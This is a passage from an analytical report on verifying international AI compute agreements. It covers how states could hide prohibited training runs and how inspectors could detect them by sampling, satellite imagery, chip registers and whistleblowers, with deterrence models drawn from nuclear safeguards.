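An inspector cannot tell from a failed check alone what caused it. Cankaya points out that a hash may fail to match because the operator cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case. Hardware in large clusters also fails often. From the interruptions Meta reported while training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. At the same rate per chip, the site with 10,000 chips would have about 1,400 failures while filling its 10,000 records.

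An operator who blames malfunctions has to explain only the prohibited records that the inspector both draws and recognizes. In the example with 760 checks, there are about two of these, alongside seven or eight false alarms from honest errors. If the operator could explain away half the genuine alarms, the effective identification probability would fall from 30% to 15%. The inspector would then need about 1,520 checks and would have to resolve about 15 false alarms.

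Lost data would be an operator's most convenient excuse, but under Cankaya's design, an operator that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check. An honest operator can protect itself by keeping backups.

The operator could also report chips as broken while using them for the banned run. Cankaya and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious failure rates, which the inspector can do by checking the total number of reported failures. Suppose the operator invents 100 failures on top of the usual 1,400. If failures are independent and the inspector knows the normal rate exactly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the increase about 84% of the time. But this is only a 7% increase, and a new generation of chips or a hot summer might change the rate by as much.

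Cankaya warns that a state has less reason to fear detection if it knows that inspectors accept malfunctions as an excuse, but that the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every technical error as a violation. The two sides would therefore have to test the system long enough to learn which errors are normal, and agree beforehand on a procedure that reveals more and more information until it is clear whether a problem was accidental or deliberate. Baker and colleagues list possible steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty. Nobody has yet worked out when a doubtful finding should trigger the next step.

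### A significant quantity that shrinks

The sampling formula also needs a goal amount, such as the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. People disagree about this figure, but the amount of plutonium a bomb requires does not fall by a large factor every year.

Computing has no equivalent. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They set their limit somewhat below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They consider models of that size safe with 2025 methods and want to leave a margin for progress. Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher.

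Any such limit becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the yearly fall at about sixfold.

An agreement's rules for counting computing also matter. When a developer trains a small model on data that a larger one produced, Aguirre would count the computing used to train both models towards the limit.

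Suppose an agreement aims to prevent any model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. In the data center with 10,000 records, the number of prohibited records then falls every year, so the inspector has to check a larger share of the records to keep the same 90% chance of detection. The table assumes that the inspector always recognizes a prohibited record when checking it.

| Years from now | Prohibited records, threefold gain a year | Checks | Prohibited records, sixfold gain a year | Checks |
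|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 228 | 100 | 228 |
| 1 | 34 | 655 | 17 | 1,267 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,746 | 3 | 5,359 |
| 3 | 4 | 4,377 | 1 | 9,000 |

At the sixfold rate, the inspector needs about 1,270 checks after one year and has to check most of the records after two. Smaller records would reduce the amount of work that has to be repeated. With records of 10²⁰ FLOP, the inspector would need about 48,000 checks in the third year, but these would cover less than 5% of the site's work. If each check still had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the inspector would also have to investigate about 480 false alarms.

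These figures depend on the inspector knowing how efficient the inspectee's methods are. If a state secretly found a way to train the same model with a sixth of the computing, an inspector who still made 228 checks would have a 32% chance of detecting the run instead of 90%. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone reduced the computing required by a factor of about seven.

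The registration rule would become outdated in the same way. Sixteen H100s need two years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, but after a sixfold gain in training efficiency they could train an equally capable one in about four months. The agreement would then have to require registration of smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

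The draft treaty restricts research to slow this process. It bans work on more efficient training of general-purpose models and on better AI chips, and it allows only approved techniques in training runs above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors who watch those runs might also notice if efficiency improved despite the ban. If it did, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days. Keeping them lower after that would require the agreement of the United States and China.

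Inspectors probably could not enforce a ban on research as well as a limit on computing. An idea leaves no gap in a data center's accounts, and researchers can test some ideas on a few chips. Baker and colleagues think that preventing a given capability indefinitely is probably not viable. In their view, inspectors should concentrate on the most advanced models, so that states can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before others can reproduce those capabilities with less computing.

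## Data centers missing from the declared list

The sampling methods described so far start from a list of sites or records that the inspectee supplies. Suppose a state declares 100 data centers and carries out a banned training run in a 101st. An inspector who checked every record at the 100 declared sites would have no chance of finding the run, and the results would look exactly like those from an honest state.

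### A declared route and a hidden route

A state that wants to do prohibited work can do it at a declared site, where the inspector detects it with probability P_D, or at a hidden one, where the inspector detects it with probability P_H. If the state gains d from success and loses b from detection in either case, it chooses the option with the lower detection probability. Effort spent raising the higher probability further is wasted. This is the allocation rule for several sites, with all undeclared locations treated as one more site.

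Suppose the inspector has 20 teams. Each team adds 4 percentage points to P_D if it works at declared sites, but only 1 point to P_H if it searches for hidden ones. As before, d is 1 and b is 4, so the deterrence threshold is 20%. The last two columns show the most the state can gain by violating, first if both routes cost the same and then if the hidden route costs an extra 0.25.

| Teams at declared sites | Teams searching | P_D | P_H | State's best payoff, equal costs | State's best payoff, hidden route costs 0.25 more |
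|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 1 (hidden) | 0.75 (hidden) |
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 10% | 0.5 (hidden) | 0.25 (hidden) |
| 5 | 15 | 20% | 15% | 0.25 (hidden) | 0 (complies) |
| 4 | 16 | 16% | 16% | 0.2 (either) | 0.2 (declared) |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 20% | 1 (declared) | 1 (declared) |

An inspector who sends all 20 teams to the declared sites reaches a P_D of 80% there but deters nothing, because a violator can use an undeclared site instead. With equal costs, the best plan sends four teams to declared sites and uses 16 to search for undeclared ones. The detection probability is then 16% at both kinds of site, and a violator still gains by violating.

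Let k be the extra cost of building and running a hidden site. The two routes are equally attractive when

P_D = P_H + k/(d + b).

With k = 0.25, the inspector should keep P_D 5 percentage points above P_H. Moving one team from the search to the declared sites achieves this, and neither route then benefits a violator. The more it costs to hide a site, the more effort the inspector can usefully spend at declared ones. If k were as large as d, the hidden route would not benefit a violator even if nobody searched for hidden sites.

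Delay deters slightly less than a cost of the same size, because a violator pays the cost even if the inspector detects the violation. If the hidden route takes so long that success is worth 0.75 instead of 1, the inspector needs a P_H of 0.75/4.75, or 15.8%, to deter the violator. With the extra cost of 0.25, 15% was enough.

For AI, k is hard to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks data centers, gives a typical capital cost of $30 billion per gigawatt in its *Methodology*. At that rate, the 100-megawatt site would cost about $3 billion, and the delay would cost about a sixth of that.

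Carnegie's figure reflects commercial returns. A government that broke an agreement for military advantage might care much more about losing a year, or much less if its rivals had all stopped. A state that hid a working data center before the agreement began has already paid for it, so k is close to 0.

### Undeclared facilities in nuclear safeguards

After the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where inspectors had regularly checked declared material in other buildings. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1995 that the agency had previously lacked both the political backing and the resources to look for covert facilities.

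Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, notes that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the IAEA appeared to meet its formal goals for timely detection while the activity continued. Those goals concern declared material, so an inspectorate can meet all of them even when P_H is close to 0.

The programme the IAEA began in 1993 led to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. States that accept it report more of their activities, such as the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples to look for traces of nuclear work. But according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded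 that these powers can't guarantee that inspectors will discover every undeclared activity. *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Glaser, Walker and Patton, 2016) points out that such plants have weak physical signatures, which limits what satellites can find.

A state can also combine the two routes, for example by diverting declared uranium and enriching it in a hidden plant. The IAEA allows for this when it decides how quickly it must detect a diversion. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes a state already has secret plants for turning diverted material into bomb parts, unless the state has an Additional Protocol in force and the agency has concluded that the state has no undeclared activities.

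The IAEA now plans its work for each state as a whole, under its State-level concept. Its staff start with acquisition path analysis, which identifies the plausible sequences of steps by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps IAEA staff do this in the same way for every state. They use it to set detection targets for the steps on each path and to find the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections that would meet those targets.

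### Acquisition paths as a game

*A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) turns acquisition path analysis into a game. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* (Listner, Canty and colleagues) explains the calculation step by step.

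Analysts draw a network in which the points are materials, such as natural or enriched uranium, and the links are processes that turn one material into another. A process can be diversion from a declared plant, misuse of a declared plant, an undeclared import or work in a clandestine plant. If a state has no declared enrichment plant, analysts remove the misuse of such plants from its network, but they keep clandestine enrichment in every state's network.

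Experts grade each process from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average grade is the length of the link, and the length of a path is the sum of its links. If l₁ is the length of the shortest path, the state's gain from path i is

dᵢ = l₁/lᵢ.

The inspector misses a violation only by missing every step on the path, so the path's non-detection probability is the product of the non-detection probabilities of its steps. Suppose the shortest path has length 2 and uses only declared plants, while a hidden path has length 4 and three steps, each of which the inspector misses 90% of the time. The gain from the hidden path is 0.5, and the inspector detects it with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. If b is 4, the deterrence threshold for this path is 0.5/4.5, or 11%, so a 27% chance of detection is enough to deter a violator from using it.

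Listner and colleagues then calculate an equilibrium in which the state can comply or take any of the paths, and the inspector chooses among combinations of measures. Repeating the calculation for different budgets shows the cheapest plan that induces compliance. However, the gains are sensitive to how the experts number their grades. Two single-step paths with grades of 1 and 2 have gains of 1 and 0.5. If the scale ran from 1 to 4, the same judgments would give gains of 1 and 0.67.

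The model also needs the probability that a clandestine plant goes undetected, which safeguards specialists long considered impossible to estimate. *Expert Elicitation and the Problem of Detecting Undeclared Activities*, by Pilat, Budlong-Sylvester and Stanbor, contrasts this probability with the well-characterized detection probabilities for declared routes. Listner and colleagues reply that without some estimate, the IAEA can't justify how it divides its budget between declared and undeclared activities, and they consider several ways to produce one.

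The simplest way to estimate the chance of detecting a violation at a hidden plant is to use the figure for declared plants. If the full set of measures has a 90% chance of detecting a violation at a declared plant, the analyst assumes 90% for hidden plants too, and 45% if only half the measures are in use. Nobody can check whether this is right. Another option is to count how many past violations inspectors detected and how many they missed. Few cases are known, and the count leaves out violations that nobody has discovered, so it probably overstates the detection rate.

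An analyst could also estimate the chance of error at each of five stages of intelligence work, from planning to the distribution of results. If each stage has a 10% chance of losing the evidence, the chance of missing a hidden plant is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A Bayesian method would start with the prior probability that a state has such a plant and update it with indicators the plant should produce. To avoid discriminating between states, the analyst would have to use the same prior for all of them, which Listner and colleagues admit is hardly realistic.

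The IAEA also has no settled answer on how to balance effort between declared and undeclared routes. *How Much is Enough?*, which applies search theory to undeclared activities, calls this an unresolved issue.

### What images and permits reveal about large data centers

A large AI data center is easier to recognize from above than a centrifuge plant. According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish it from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news, company statements, permits and satellite images. Permits are especially useful in the United States because companies normally need them for the air pollution from diesel generators, and local governments often publish them.

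On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* gives a figure of 15% for November 2025. Neither number is an estimate of P_H. The researchers look mainly for the largest sites and have covered the United States best. Many owners also announce their data centers, while a government hiding one would not publish its permits. However, an inspectorate backed by intelligence agencies could search much harder than a small institute.

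Epoch AI estimates how much power a site's computers use by counting the cooling units and their fans. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, although Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft data center and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling equipment, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

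The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two known sites. For Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, estimates based on cooling equipment range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published capacity is 300. Narrower questions were easier to answer from images. In April 2025, aerial photographs of Colossus showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The same month, the developer of a data center in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations.

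Images also help in less open countries. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them with public documents to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI computers. But the Federation of American Scientists considers such images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch; they work best when the analyst already knows where to look.

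### Why small sites are harder to find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as violating an AI agreement takes less computing, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of known chips or the tracking of new ones. The table shows why, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. It includes the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

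| Chips at the site | Power | Visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Extensive cooling equipment, generators and a substation | 7 hours | 290 days |

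Under the draft treaty, a site with 1,000 chips could complete a banned run in a month, and from above it would look like many other commercial buildings. Under Aguirre's limit, a state would need about 100,000 chips to complete a banned run within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of this size would be difficult to conceal, though they don't rule out that a state could do it. A higher limit therefore makes training at a hidden site much riskier, but also permits more powerful models.

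Koopmanschap and Barten put the boundary for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts. The figure rests on one analysis, in which an image classification program recognized every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Nobody had tried to disguise those buildings. They acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have methods that public research doesn't cover.

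Electricity records have the same problem. A constant load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size, as well as cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and other plants that run day and night. About 10,000 to 30,000 data centers use more than 0.1 megawatts, and they are hard to pick out among millions of commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the electricity company to hand over its records, which a state could prevent.

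A developer could also distribute a training run over several sites that are each below the registration threshold (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips than search for buildings. They think a state that had 5,000 AI chips could probably hide them in a cluster, which would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. A rule about buildings would also cover too many data centers, because most do little or no AI work and some house classified government networks. Chip production is easier to watch, since fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

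A chip register also takes its list from the manufacturer, whose records show how many chips it made and where it sent them, even if a state leaves a building out of its declaration. The owner then has to present each chip or explain what became of it, so random sampling works again. Suppose the register lists 20 million chips and 1,000 of them are at a hidden site. An inspector who asks to see about 46,000 randomly chosen chips has a 90% chance of picking at least one of the hidden chips.

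Honest owners lose track of chips too. If they had scrapped 0.1% of all chips without recording it, the inspector's sample would contain about 46 scrapped chips and only two or three from the hidden site. The register therefore has to record when chips are destroyed as well as when they are sold, and preferably an inspector would watch the destruction. A state that makes its own chips would also have to let inspectors into its factories, because otherwise it could falsify the manufacturer's records.

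Chips sold before the agreement are the largest gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but that many chips could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 40 minutes and 10²⁷ in a month.

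If inspectors accounted for every new chip, hidden data centers could use only old ones. These would gradually fail, although better training methods would let a state do more with those that still worked. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible now and expect it to remain so for some years. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data center construction as well as chips, since neither method is complete.

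### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate part of verification. Whistleblowers can contribute to it because some people will know about a hidden site. Suppose each person who knows about a site independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 87% for a site known to 200 people, 39% for 50 and 10% for ten. Small sites are again harder to find because they need fewer staff. The 1% figure could be too high, since a state would choose people it trusted and might threaten their families.

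In a challenge inspection, the inspector demands access at short notice to a place the state has not declared. Such visits are unlikely to find a hidden site without a lead. If the inspector chose 50 buildings a year at random from 1,000 candidates, a hidden site among them would have a 5% chance of being inspected that year. With 20,000 candidates, the chance would be 0.25%. But if a whistleblower's report narrowed the search to ten buildings, five visits would have a 50% chance of including the hidden site. The inspector could also use a visit to clear a building that looked suspicious in satellite images.

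*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that no single method is foolproof, but that combining methods can cover the weaknesses of each. Combining them helps less if the same sites escape every method, as small sites might. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, and concludes that verifying rules for AI work in data centers is possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

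### What a clean result proves

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden data center, and that a search would detect a hidden data center half the time. Among 100 such states, 20 would have a hidden data center, and searches would miss ten of them. Searches would also find nothing in the 80 honest states, so a state where the search finds nothing has a 10/90, or about 11%, chance of having a hidden data center.

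This is an application of Bayes' rule. If s is the suspicion before the search and the search produces no false alarms, the suspicion after a clean result is

s(1 − P_H)/(1 − sP_H).

| Chance that the search finds a hidden site | Suspicion falls from 20% to | Suspicion falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% (no change) | 50% (no change) |
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

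The row for 0% applies to inspections that cover only declared sites. However thorough they are, these inspections don't reduce the suspicion of a hidden site, and they can increase it slightly. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance of a violation at a declared site, a 10% chance of one at a hidden site and an 80% chance of compliance. If inspections that would detect 90% of violations at declared sites find nothing, the chance of a declared violation falls to about 1%, but the chance of a hidden one rises to 11%.

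A second search with the same 50% chance of finding a site would reduce the suspicion from 11% to about 6%, but only if it could find sites that the first one had missed. If the first search failed because the site was too small to recognize from above, more images of the same kind would leave the suspicion at 11%. Glaser and colleagues note that concluding that a state has no undeclared sites requires proving a negative. As long as a search can miss a site, a clean result can't reduce the suspicion to 0.

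The result also depends on P_H, the chance that the search finds a hidden site, which nobody has measured for AI. If that chance were really 10% but the inspector believed it was 50%, the inspector would report a suspicion of 11% instead of the correct 18%.

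## Whether the risk of detection would deter a state from prohibited AI work

With a penalty four times the gain, a detection probability of 20% is enough to deter a violation. A state that broke an AI agreement might have much more to gain and less to lose. The probability needed for deterrence rises to 50% if the gain equals the penalty, 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty, and 99% if it is 99 times the penalty. An inspector with a 16% chance of detecting a violation would deter only a state whose penalty was more than five times its gain.

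### What a state could gain

Scher and Thiergart expect that the benefits of breaking an AI agreement may look very large to governments. They therefore assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and potentially billions more on defeating verification.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Competition becomes fiercer when Root adds the chance that advanced AI will produce powerful new weapons.

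A state would gain most from prohibited AI work if a lead in AI let it dominate the others permanently. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a leading state that expected this would have no incentive to accept monitoring. Daley considers an agreement most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

The risk of detection might not deter a state from prohibited AI work. According to Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, an AI capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, because chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Rivals could then catch up with a violator, but falling costs also allow more parties to afford a violation.

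A violator would also face the dangers of the AI it built. Root finds that cooperation can become attractive once the model includes risks such as misuse and AI that its developers fail to control.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, illustrates these considerations with numbers. Two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop making their AI more capable. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, and 1 if both race. If one advances secretly and its rival does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its programme and both race. Relative to compliance, the gain d is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, the penalty b is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the deterrence threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

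These payoffs come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them advances alone. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A successful secret advance is therefore worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

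If control is worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold rises from 32% to 54%. But it stays below 70% however valuable control becomes, because the penalty grows with the gain. A state that values control more also has more to lose from returning to a race that it has a 40% chance of not surviving. Deterrence therefore doesn't always require near-certain detection, even when the prize is enormous, provided that detection deprives the violator of its advantage.

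The threshold also depends on how dangerous a government thinks a secret advance would be. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% instead of 20%, the threshold falls to 12%. If it puts the chance at 34%, a secret advance is worth no more than the pause even if nobody detects it. A government that trusted its own engineers enough to put the chance at 10% would have a threshold of 44%.

The terms of an agreement can also reduce the gain from defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in features for enforcing rules. It argues that an agreement is more stable if defecting first only slightly increases a country's chance of winning the AI race, and that verification helps by making a large lead harder to build.

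### Who would impose the penalty

Studies of AI verification usually cover detection but not the response to it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what response would deter a violator, and Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement outside their scope. Baker and colleagues list enforcement among the broader problems that verification faces, though they think these problems may be manageable.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would respond to breaches first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues also cite cases in which countries have intervened to stop breaches of arms control agreements. Daley proposes that the parties agree on consequences in advance, such as more intensive inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

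Using force against a state's nuclear sites can destroy equipment, but it can also lead the state to keep inspectors out. Iran is a recent example. Israel launched a 12-day war against Iran in 2025, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026), in *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, report that Iran had since kept the IAEA out of its enrichment sites. The agency could no longer verify a stockpile thought to be large enough for as many as ten nuclear weapons. In June 2026, the agency's head said that inspections would happen under an interim deal between the United States and Iran, but an Iranian spokesman had said the day before that none were scheduled at the bombed sites.

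Attacking data centers in the United States or China would be far more dangerous, since both have nuclear weapons. Both can also veto binding sanctions in the UN Security Council. Other countries could impose their own sanctions, but they would have to give up trade with one of the world's two largest economies.

A violator may therefore doubt that anyone will act. If it expects a response to only half of all detections, and expects to keep its gain otherwise, the detection probability has to be twice as high to deter it, or 64% in Gan's example. If the original threshold was above 50%, even certain detection would not deter the violator.

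Gan's penalty is that the rival resumes its own development, which a great power can do without a court or coalition. But the threat works only if the rival would rather race than keep waiting. In the main example it would, because racing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.6.

The dangers of AI can reduce the gain from a violation, but they can also make the threat of a response less credible. In Gan's simulation of AI development, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

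### Training may finish before inspectors notice

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took just under two months on 2,048 chips. If an inspector visited once a year on Diamond's random schedule, with an expected delay of 4.4 months, a two-month run starting on 1 January would have an 82% chance of finishing before the visit.

Inspectors would have even less time to catch a run at a larger site. A site with 10,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit in three days, and one with 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A few visits a year could be expected to catch a run in progress only if its size were near Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

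Daley writes that a system that detects a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley therefore calls for monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. The network gateways and chip counters that could provide such monitoring are still under development.

Inspectors can weigh diverted plutonium when a state returns it, but they have no reliable way to confirm that a state has deleted every copy of a trained model, which it can store on drives in any number of places. A state caught too late therefore keeps the gain d even if it suffers the penalty b. The violation is then worth d − Pb, so deterrence requires P ≥ d/b instead of d/(d + b).

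| Gain divided by penalty | Detection probability needed if detection stops the violation | Detection probability needed if the violator keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | No probability is enough |
| 99 | 99% | No probability is enough |

Late detection deters a state almost as well as early detection when the state would gain little from prohibited work, but it doesn't deter at all when the gain is larger than the penalty.

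A violator that keeps the file may still not get the whole gain. It needs chips to run the model, and using them would give inspectors another chance to detect the violation. Its advantage also shrinks as others catch up. Sytsma recommends using any time gained from controls to develop defences and to restrict the other things someone would need to do harm with a model.

Gan measures timeliness by how long the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress had come from the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these remain to learn from as the gap closes. A 32% chance that the leader detects the prohibited work within those 12 months is enough to deter the follower, which corresponds to an average wait of 31 months before detection.

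At that level of monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. The follower complies because it expects to do worse by attempting one, so deterrence depends on the leader being right about the follower's payoffs. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for in this example.

The countries also keep accumulating chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret advance would take less time the later it began.

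| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Longest average wait for a finding that still deters | Is monitoring worth its cost to both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would delay it to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

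If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up sooner, in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the assumed cost the two countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start.

Gan's dates depend on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that advances from the start overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would gain little from its secret advance.

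### If nobody can measure the payoffs

All these thresholds depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values the model assigns to survival and control. Governments may not know what a lead in AI would be worth to them, and they have reasons to mislead others about it. An analyst can justify a threshold of 32% by setting the value of control at 4, or 54% by setting it at 10.

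The IAEA has one way to avoid this problem. It sets goals for how much material it wants to detect, how soon and with what probability, which it can do without estimating how much a particular state wants a bomb. An AI inspectorate could likewise aim for a 90% chance of detecting a run above a certain size within a month, and apply the same goal to every state.

Such a goal still implies a judgment about deterrence, since even a 90% target deters only states whose gain is at most nine times the penalty. But negotiators can agree on a target without agreeing on what each government wants.

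Agreement may still be hard to reach. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that technical evidence limits the plausible choices, but that politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban, for instance, argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible in principle, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of evading it as proof that nobody can verify it.

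Inspections can also reassure states that comply, which makes them useful even if they deter no one. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as ways to give one party more confidence that the other is following the rules. A state that is willing to comply may still leave an agreement if it fears its rival is cheating.

In Gan's example, pausing is worth 2.5 to a country if its rival also pauses and 0.6 if the rival secretly advances, while an open race is worth 1. The country should therefore keep pausing as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below 79%. If pausing while the rival cheats were worth −5 instead of 0.6, that threshold would fall to 20%. A country with a suspicion of 30% would then leave the pause. But if a search with a 50% chance of finding any violation found nothing, the suspicion would fall to 18% and the country would stay. The search can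 reassure the country in this way whether or not the rival was ever tempted to cheat.

### What inspection rights states have accepted

States have often disagreed about how many inspections to allow. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. More inspections would have given each side greater assurance but also more opportunities to spy. The treaty that the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections.

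Later agreements allowed much more. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and had still not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. If a state had 100 declared data centers and could commit a violation at any one of them, inspectors who visited 18 different centers would have an 18% chance of detecting it, even if they never missed a violation at a center they visited. That would deter the state only if the penalty for being caught was at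 least 4.6 times the gain from an undetected violation.

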